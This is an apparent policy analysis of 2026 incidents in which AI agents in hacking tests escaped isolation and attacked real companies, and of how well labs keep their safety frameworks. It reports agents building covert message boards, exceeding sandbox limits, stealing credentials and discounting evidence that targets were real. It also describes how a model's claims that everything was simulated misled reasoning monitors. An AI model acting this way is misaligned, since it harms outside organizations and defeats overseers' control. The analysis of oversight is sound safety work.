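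If an AI law required approval for "high-risk experiments" without defining them, a company racing to finish a model would probably classify very few of its experiments as high-risk, while a regulator that expected blame for the next accident might classify hundreds that way. The 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated" would help a little, because it at least specifies roughly how likely the bad result has to be. Published examples of experiments that do and don't need approval would probably help more.

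A pause is simpler to order than a review because nobody has to judge each project until afterwards. The two flu projects that the group eventually approved waited more than four years. OpenAI could start reviewing its own paused work within weeks because its staff already knew the projects and had the authority to restart them. A government that paused AI experiments would need people with similar knowledge and authority in place before the pause began, and a deadline for deciding on each project.

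## What prior review could have caught in the 2026 break-ins

Between July and September 2026, four frontier developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The companies have published enough of the dates and decisions for readers to work out roughly what a reviewer would have known before each test began.

### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It gave the tasks to agents, copies of a model that act autonomously using software tools, which were supposed to work separately from one another and without internet access. Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review tied to release would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, now public, played a smaller part.

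According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, the problems began well before the break-in. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26, agents had also broken the rules by accessing the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around then.

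On June 27 a security tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required". Agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal server the day before, and they kept using it until it crashed under the load late on July 4.

Responders discovered the takeover on July 5. They took the server offline, repaired the weaknesses they knew about and built a replacement, which happened to clear the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet within about a day and soon had a new message board. On July 11 they entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations, and continued until July 13. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections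 of code.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted it to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own network, where agents had by then read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 20 the staff found credentials that matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

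In that first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the July 19 alert, but that alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. It also came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

The best independent evidence about the scale is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

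The investigators looked mostly at July 7 to 13, and the earlier incidents during training were outside their scope. Their work therefore supports the account of the attack, but the account of the warning signs in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the records.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written-out reasoning, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company estimates its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident using what it had learned about this kind of behavior.

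### Whether the attack was foreseeable

Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, concludes that OpenAI's disclosures "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable". Its main facts match OpenAI's reports, including the advice on June 27 and the decision to resume testing on July 7. The group says OpenAI took a week to realize what had happened, which is correct if measured from the end of the attack. OpenAI took nine days from the agents' first entry into Hugging Face.

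The group also describes more than 17,000 actions in a weekend-long attack. The number is right, but the actions took longer than a weekend. The Decoder gives Hugging Face's count as about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face later corrected the duration, saying that the recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half of them.

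It seems fair to call the break-ins "avoidable". OpenAI had suitable monitors but didn't use them on this test, and it had several chances to stop. It concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post published the same day it says they "should" have.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI could have foreseen. After May, some of its staff knew that agents could get around the restrictions, so they had reason to expect another escape. There were also signs pointing to Hugging Face. In May, agents in other runs had used Hugging Face credentials they found on the internet and had created a repository there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity with the July attack, and its report doesn't establish that anybody noticed the activity at the time. A search of the May records in early June might have found it, but only if someone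 had asked for one.

Not For Private Gain also asks whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI has described the committee's oversight of the investigation after July 21, but not what the committee knew before then.

### Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23. It stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day after finding signs of internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

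All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional organization's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

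Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It recognized that the company was real but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

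Anthropic first called these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' behavior, but withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the records, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had discounted signs that the internet was real because those signs got in the way of the task. They also found that the research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

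The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and the company found it in August while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as these four.

Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company during a test by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which an agent got online by exploiting an unknown flaw. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), sent two days after the disclosure, describes all of these cases as models' "successful efforts" to get unauthorized internet access. A prior reviewer could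 find an open connection much more easily than an unknown flaw.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies during Irregular's tests in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional target again shared its name with a real company, and that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular said it told the relevant developers in late July about the problem. Google publicly confirmed the incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

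The accounts differ on how the mistake arose. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that such tests typically had internet access, and that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Both accounts could be true if each side made assumptions about the connection and never checked them with the other.

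The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a further case on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

| Case | What the testers knew or believed before the start | What a reviewer could have asked | What only live monitoring could show | What the later investigation added |
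|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Reduced safeguards; no direct internet access; agents had already taken over a server | What did the agents do in May and June? Are the reasoning monitors on? | Agents were online and in contact again from July 8 | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds |
| Anthropic, January onward | Safeguards off; internet supposedly closed | Has anyone tested the connection? Does the prompt say which systems are off limits? | The model had reached real systems, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours | A fourth incident; models had discounted evidence that targets were real |
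| Meta, disclosed in August | A hacking test run by an outside partner; internet supposedly closed | Who approved reduced refusals? Who is watching the test? | The model was attacking a real organization | The cause was a configuration error at Irregular |
| Google, May | A fictional target; internet supposedly closed | Does a real company have the same name? | The model had entered a real company's systems | The cause was the same as in other developers' cases |
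| UK AI Security Institute, disclosed in August | Safeguards off; internet deliberately open | Does the test need the live internet? What may the model do there? | The model was going beyond what the testers had authorized | Anthropic planned a separate assessment |

### Whether a reviewer would have refused

Supporters of prior authorization can argue that a careful reviewer would have prevented these break-ins. Critics can reply that the reviewer would have read a reassuring description and approved the test.

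If the ExploitGym team had applied for permission in the spring, before anyone had noticed the message board, it would have explained that OpenAI needed to know how well its models could hack in order to choose safeguards. It would probably have described the test setup as "a highly isolated environment", the phrase used in the July 21 disclosure. OpenAI says it had tested and validated that environment. The agents later escaped through flaws that even the software's maker didn't know about, so a reviewer could not have looked them up. A reasonable committee would probably have approved the application.

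However, a reviewer can approve a test with conditions, as the government's pathogen reviewers did with the two flu projects. The same description mentioned one opening in the isolation, a shared server that let models install software. A reviewer could have asked whether the team could copy the necessary software in beforehand and close the opening. OpenAI removed the server from that environment after the attack, so closing the opening was possible, though it may have slowed the research.

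The reviewer could also have asked whether all the tasks could be solved. The experts who built ExploitGym had suspected that some were impossible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the board. A time limit, or a way for an agent to report that a task was impossible, might have removed much of the pressure to cheat. But either change could also have made the test worse at measuring the models' full ability, which was its purpose.

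Another condition could have limited which protections the team switched off. A hacking test has to remove refusals, but it may not have to remove the other protections. OpenAI found afterward that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside the task more than a hundredfold. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI did not report how these changes would affect the models' scores. Still, a reviewer could have asked the team to justify each missing protection, including the reasoning monitors.

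A review on paper would probably have missed the open connection in Irregular's tests. But a reviewer who asked someone to open a public web page from the test machine would have found it in a few minutes. Anthropic concluded that checking all the connections beforehand would have helped.

Eight of the ten incidents described here took place in Irregular's tests: four with Anthropic's models, three with Google's and one with Meta's. Checking the connection could probably have prevented all eight, if the error was already present at the time. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because their environment had no direct connection to find. The UK institute would have learned nothing new from the check.

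A connection test takes little work per run because it checks the test environment, which a company can use thousands of times. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A committee would have had little chance of identifying those six in advance, but it could have required one connection test before the first run and another after any change to the network.

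We can learn little from these figures about how often a cautious reviewer would delay a good test, because they cover only cases where something went wrong and somebody later found it. There is no similar list of risky-looking tests that ended safely.

The cases also don't clearly show that outside permission would have worked better than internal approval. Irregular was independent of the developers, and the UK institute is a government body with experienced testers, yet both ran tests in which models reached real systems. An outside agency would probably have received the same description of OpenAI's environment that managers had, but it might have been better at spreading a warning. If one agency had approved Irregular's tests for every developer, a break-in involving Claude could have led it to check Gemini's test too. That check happened informally in late July, two months after Google's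 incidents.

### Fresh approval after a warning sign

By July 7 OpenAI knew much more about the danger than a reviewer could have in the spring. Its staff had seen agents get past restrictions, and responders had just repaired a server that agents had taken over. The missing step may have been a second approval before the company let the tests continue.

| Warning sign | What OpenAI did | Time left before agents entered Hugging Face |
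|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what the message board meant | About six weeks |
| June 27: responders linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Two weeks |
| July 5: responders found that agents had taken over a server | Staff repaired and replaced the server, and testing resumed on July 7 | Six days |

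A rule requiring fresh approval would make testers stop a test once a model got past a restriction, and they could restart it only after someone outside the team agreed. Ethics boards and the 2026 pathogen policy already have somewhat similar rules for unexpected problems.

The June 27 decision shows why it matters whether a run continues or stops by default after an alarm. OpenAI's alarm worked, and responders soon traced it to the right test. But the run would continue unless somebody stopped it, and the on-call staff saw no need to. If the run had stopped automatically, somebody would have had to argue for restarting it, and a reviewer could have asked why agents supposed to be working alone had a message board.

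Pausing training in late May to fix the environment might have done even more good. The research model that led the July attack was in training while agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorized communication, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. In some cases, training had also rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to access. With a pause in May, the model might not have learned these habits so well. By July the model was finished, and a reviewer could only have restricted where it ran.

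This argument is weakest on what a reviewer would have done on July 7. The responders had blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported a flaw to the software's maker. On July 6, agents' first three attempts to reach the internet through the replacement server had failed. If a reviewer had asked for a test of the repair on July 7, the repair might well have passed, but agents found another way out on July 8.

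A good reviewer would therefore have had to ask about the agents as well as the server. OpenAI had kept a copy of the old server's storage, so somebody could have read the messages on it and found agents exchanging credentials and methods. That was a reason to expect the agents to look for another route. The reviewer could then have allowed the tests to resume with reasoning monitors on and staff ready to stop the tests. If OpenAI's estimate is right, those monitors would have given staff more than a day to act before the attack reached Hugging Face.

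This depends on the reviewer receiving the whole history. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders had seen it again in June, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders in charge of the July response. A reviewer who got only the July incident file might have known no more than those leaders. The application to restart should therefore list every earlier time a model in the same environment got past a restriction, and both the security and research teams should have to sign it.

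Companies would also need a threshold for stopping work, because models try odd things so often that stopping every time would halt most of it. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, the first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and the search confirmed only the four serious incidents the company already knew about. A better rule would stop work when a model gets past a restriction and send failed attempts to an ordinary review. OpenAI's agents had met that stricter threshold by May 26.

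OpenAI adopted parts of this idea afterward. It blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and did not automatically let even its lower-risk hacking tests resume. In August it said its new incident plan would set out which behavior staff must escalate and who may stop a run or approve restarting it, but it did not publicly name those people. If the head of the testing team approves the restart, that approval may add little to the first one.

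Fresh approval would not have helped with the first incident at Anthropic, because nobody noticed a warning sign. That break-in happened in January, about three months before the earliest of the other three, in April. If Anthropic had found it within a few weeks, the company and Irregular could have checked the connection and perhaps prevented the later incidents, including Google's in May. Anthropic found it in August, after the harm had been done. Prompt review of finished tests can therefore serve as prior review for the next ones, but Anthropic did not search its finished tests systematically until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

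Anthropic has since tested how well automated monitors would have caught its first three incidents. New monitors that can block a model's actions as it works reliably caught this sort of behavior. Separate monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion. A rule for stopping a test should therefore depend partly on facts that the model's explanations can't change, such as whether the test machine has connected to an outside address.

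## How well companies have kept their own rules

A rule for approving or stopping experiments protects people only if the company follows it when doing so hurts its business. Blocking the hacking test a week before a launch, when a competitor has just released a stronger model, may hurt the company badly. Outsiders can learn much more about internal approval from that decision than from one made on a quiet weekend, when little is at stake, but they rarely see decisions made under such pressure. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and more of it is about releases and whole models than about single experiments.

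### Delays the companies accepted

Some of the best evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can work is Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure. Kolter chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain quotes him as recalling "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

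Kolter was testifying in court, and he was in a position to know. Not For Private Gain, which has no reason to flatter OpenAI, calls the testimony encouraging. But he was describing his own committee's work, in a case against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that the public lacks details about when and why the committee used its powers. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. His two examples also concern finished models, so they are little help in judging how OpenAI would treat an objection to the hacking test.

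The committee may also lack the means to press a serious objection. Its members are part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who doesn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's agreements with the state attorneys general required a second such director by late October 2026, but as of September the company hadn't named one. It had added two people to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

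In a more expensive test, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests found significant progress in coding and hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). It put its largest training run on hold and stopped about two weeks of other training. Constantin reports that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing work.

Outsiders know about the delay to OpenAI's flagship model mainly from OpenAI itself, but a company has little to gain by inventing such a delay. The timing is a bigger weakness in the evidence, because OpenAI paused less than three weeks after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, while journalists were asking whether it was following its own rules. It might have behaved differently if nobody outside the company had known there was a problem.

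In October, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in a reply to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had listed Anthropic decisions that seemed to contradict its stated caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the exchange. Amodei cited sacrifices including using strict filters against biological misuse, delaying Mythos, supporting SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices, though he thinks other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

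Only the filters and the Mythos delay have much to do with safety rules for models. The other two are a political position and a choice of customers. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next big training run is limited as evidence for a different reason. No published rule appears to have required it, and managers who choose a delay themselves might still overrule a reviewer who ordered one.

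### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for hacking under the company's Preparedness Framework. Safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had skipped the protections against misbehavior that the framework requires before large-scale internal use of such a model. OpenAI disputed this. According to Nolan, the company said the framework required them only when strong hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy.

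OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that needs frequent instructions has fewer chances to do harm unobserved. However, OpenAI interpreted the rule and judged whether the model met it. The critics could argue about the published wording, but they couldn't see how staff were using the model inside the company. Some of them alleged that the release broke SB 53, but a court would have to decide what the framework meant.

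In July, the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had complained in February, asked where the safeguards were now, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said monitoring had not been running because the company underestimated what the model could do.

This was a serious lapse, but it may not have broken the rule that critics cited in February, because that rule covers large-scale internal use and the July attack happened during an evaluation. OpenAI could therefore have run the hacking test without monitors and still fully followed its framework.

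### Whether the July models were Critical

It mattered more whether the July models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. To reach that level, a model must be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" without human help, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

Calvin told Fortune that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it had met the definition. The Midas Project's founder agreed but saw how OpenAI might dispute it. The flaws that the models exploited may not have covered all severity levels, which might require, for example, taking control of the core of an operating system. The second route is also uncertain because somebody would have to decide whether Hugging Face was well defended, and whether an attack by about 700 cooperating agents shows what one model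 can do.

These critics spoke four days after OpenAI's first disclosure and a month before its technical report, so they knew far less than the company about what had happened. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and promised to publish a report after its review. On September 1, it described Astra as its first model to reach Critical for hacking, which implies that OpenAI judged neither of the July models to have reached that level.

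OpenAI may be right about that. But a threshold that only the company can interpret doesn't restrain it much, particularly if the company can wait weeks before giving its interpretation.

### Astra and the unwritten standard

OpenAI had deferred writing the protections for a Critical model. In a November 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, it wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model".

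Nine months later, OpenAI concluded that Astra might already be at that level, and the update wasn't ready. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI still hadn't written the missing standards into the framework, and that its protections for Astra were "being improvised at the moment of need". Those protections included isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring.

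Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own announcements, so the disagreement is about how to judge them. OpenAI clearly missed its own expectation of having the standards ready first. It is less clear whether it broke the promise to halt. The framework called for a halt to further development, and OpenAI paused only some of its work. A defender could answer that OpenAI didn't yet have a firm finding in August, and that the purpose of halting was to get stronger protections in place, which OpenAI had done by the time it restarted the big run.

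That defense seems partly right. But OpenAI was deciding what was safe enough while an important model depended on the decision, which is when a company is most tempted to set a low standard. It published a fuller account of its protections on November 18, eleven weeks after announcing that Astra was Critical.

### The Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July, between the Hugging Face attack and the Astra decision. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but The Next Web notes that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and hacking.

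The Next Web based its article on the newspaper's report, so it isn't independent confirmation, and later admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety groups, one for superalignment (controlling AI much smarter than people) and one for AGI readiness. It added that OpenAI's head of safety left in July and that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

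Critics worry that no single team now sees all the risks together or has clear responsibility for calling a model Critical. But a specialist who works beside the engineers may learn about a problem sooner than a central team would. In August, after the reported breakup, OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, so the change didn't stop it from reaching a conclusion that would cost it money. The reorganization is weak evidence either way unless somebody can show that it caused a warning to be missed.

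### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had better information about Anthropic than most critics have about OpenAI. In October, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had made this argument in its August report, which covered models up to July 15, and had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

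Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that estimate on a chain of claims. The first is that Anthropic's models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. The second is that the kinds of misbehavior Anthropic knows about would do little harm. The third is that a severe hidden tendency running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely, which Anthropic bases partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its own tests. The last is that Anthropic's protections would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave, though it considers this only "somewhat likely" in the worst case, where the model has a severe hidden tendency.

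METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

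METR's agreement should therefore do little to reassure a manager deciding whether to approve the hacking test on Anthropic's next model. That model will probably be more capable, so the main reason for thinking the risk was low may no longer apply, and the doubts about testing and monitoring would remain.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they depended on the company's account of its own systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers say the company's feedback didn't change their conclusions. This makes their criticism more convincing.

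METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, after reviewing the claim in Anthropic's February report that there was very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim.

Anthropic gave METR much more access in the autumn. From October 15, six METR staff could use the company's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). With this access, METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

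The disagreement was over a small difference. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to two.

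METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, but it means the public can't check most of that evidence and has to trust METR.

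*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and that the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks that if METR were bound by the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

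METR's repeated criticism shows that these ties haven't led it to simply repeat the company's claims. A reviewer with weaker ties might have been harsher, but might also have struggled to get the same access. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can report that Anthropic probably crossed a threshold but can't make the company stop.

Anthropic also admitted several lapses in the August report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and had let its grading influence models' written-out reasoning. That influence can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The admissions are probably accurate, since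 companies rarely gain from publishing their lapses, but they could cover only the lapses Anthropic had found.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute covers more companies but can see much less of what happens inside them. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

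The experts worked from public documents and a voluntary company survey. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind reflects broad agreement or one or two strong opinions. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

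The institute also has a point of view, since it campaigns for strict limits on AI. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Calvin works. Because the critics in these disputes overlap, their three criticisms shouldn't count as three separate findings, though that doesn't make them wrong.

The index mostly measures the quality of a company's rules and how much it discloses, not whether staff follow them, so a company could score well for a strict framework that it quietly ignored. The index is better evidence of how the rules change, because anyone can compare published versions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign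 that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

A company can avoid breaking a rule by loosening it first. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train models beyond what its safeguards could handle, and in the same month it gave its staff access to Mythos Preview. Nobody has shown that the old promise would have blocked that model, and Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. But an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic followed its current policy would miss the most important change to that policy.

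OpenAI and Anthropic have also each written a separate, narrower framework to comply with the law. Calvin says that Anthropic's has no binding provisions on internal deployment, and Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. If they are right, the promises that matter most for the hacking test are largely ones a company can break without legal penalty.

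The institute's 2025 survey has rare information on the order in which companies test and use their models. OpenAI answered that outside testers had finished their safety tests after its staff were already using the models widely. The institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model. Other companies' answers about internal use ranged from no formal requirements to requiring the same effort as for a public release.

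On a survey question closer to the hacking test, two companies said that staff who want a helpful-only model must apply with a legitimate research need and get access only for a limited time. This is a form of internal approval, although the company approves the person's access rather than each experiment. The survey can't show how often managers reject applications or whether researchers sometimes get access without applying.

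### What outsiders don't see

The public hears about failures that outsiders noticed and successes that companies chose to describe. It rarely hears about cases where a reviewer quietly stopped a bad experiment, or where a manager overruled a reviewer and avoided harm by luck.

Some failures stay hidden for months. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, impersonating its administrator in May. OpenAI seems to have known long before the public learned of it in September, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026). Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August. Successes can stay hidden too, since a company that refused a dangerous experiment might not want to tell its competitors what it was.

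A clean public record proves little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose reviewers at each of two companies object to 20 experiments in a year. Managers overrule two of the objections at the careful company and 18 at the careless one. Each experiment that goes ahead over an objection has a 5% chance of causing an accident that becomes public.

The careful company has about a 90% chance of getting through the year without a public accident (0.95²), and the careless company has about a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸). An outsider who starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be either kind should, after a clean year, be only about 69% confident that it is the careful kind. With a list of overruled objections, the outsider could tell which kind it is.

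### Records that would settle it

The most useful record would be a log of every risky experiment, including the ones nobody thought worth mentioning. For the hacking test, it would show when the researchers applied, who decided, what conditions the reviewer set and when the test began. An auditor could calculate how often experiments started before approval, how often reviewers refused or changed them, and how often a manager overruled a refusal. The log should also record any change to the rules and which models and experiments were awaiting a decision at the time.

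If reviewers approve 98% of applications, they may be careless, or researchers may have learned not to propose bad experiments. It would help to look separately at cases where a refusal would have delayed a launch or a major training run. If reviewers objected to 10% of ordinary experiments but none of the urgent ones, they were probably giving way to pressure.

Different disputes call for different records.

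| Question | Who has spoken, and what they could see | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can OpenAI's board committee hold up a model? | Kolter, from inside the committee | The date, reason and length of each delay, and any request that executives resisted |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards? | Critics, from public documents; OpenAI, from its own tests | The autonomy results, and notes showing when OpenAI settled on its reading of the rule |
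| Were the July models Critical? | Critics, from the first disclosure; OpenAI, from its full records | The written decision on each model, with any dissent |
| Did reorganizing Preparedness weaken it? | The Financial Times; OpenAI, which denies disbanding the team | The names of those who could declare a model Critical before and after July |
| Would Anthropic notice a badly misaligned model? | METR, from Anthropic's internal report | The share of deliberately planted problems that its tests and monitors caught |

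OpenAI could publish some of this in the annual report on its progress toward its mission, which its agreements with the attorneys general require. The first report was due soon after the late-October anniversary of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain wants it to cover when the Safety and Security Committee used its powers and how the committee is staffed. The group also asks OpenAI to publish the contract language that defines "safety and security" decisions, because nobody outside the company knows which decisions the committee has a right to approve.

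A full log could reveal a company's research plans, so companies have a good reason not to publish the applications. They could still publish the totals, because a competitor would learn very little about building a model from knowing that reviewers refused 12 experiments and managers overruled three of those refusals. Evaluators with the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic could read the full log and publish only the totals.

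## What waiting for approval costs

Suppose a reviewer takes two weeks to decide on the hacking test. The researchers spend some of that time writing the application and answering questions, and the machines they booked may sit idle. Competitors keep working. The company also learns two weeks later whether its model can hack into a hospital. These burdens fall on different people, and a company can reduce some much more easily than others.

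Researchers' time is the easiest loss to measure. It can be large when many boards review the same plan. Getting approval for the study of 43 veterans' clinics, for example, took more than two years of one person's work. An AI company would usually need approval from one reviewer, and its researchers could do other work while they waited.

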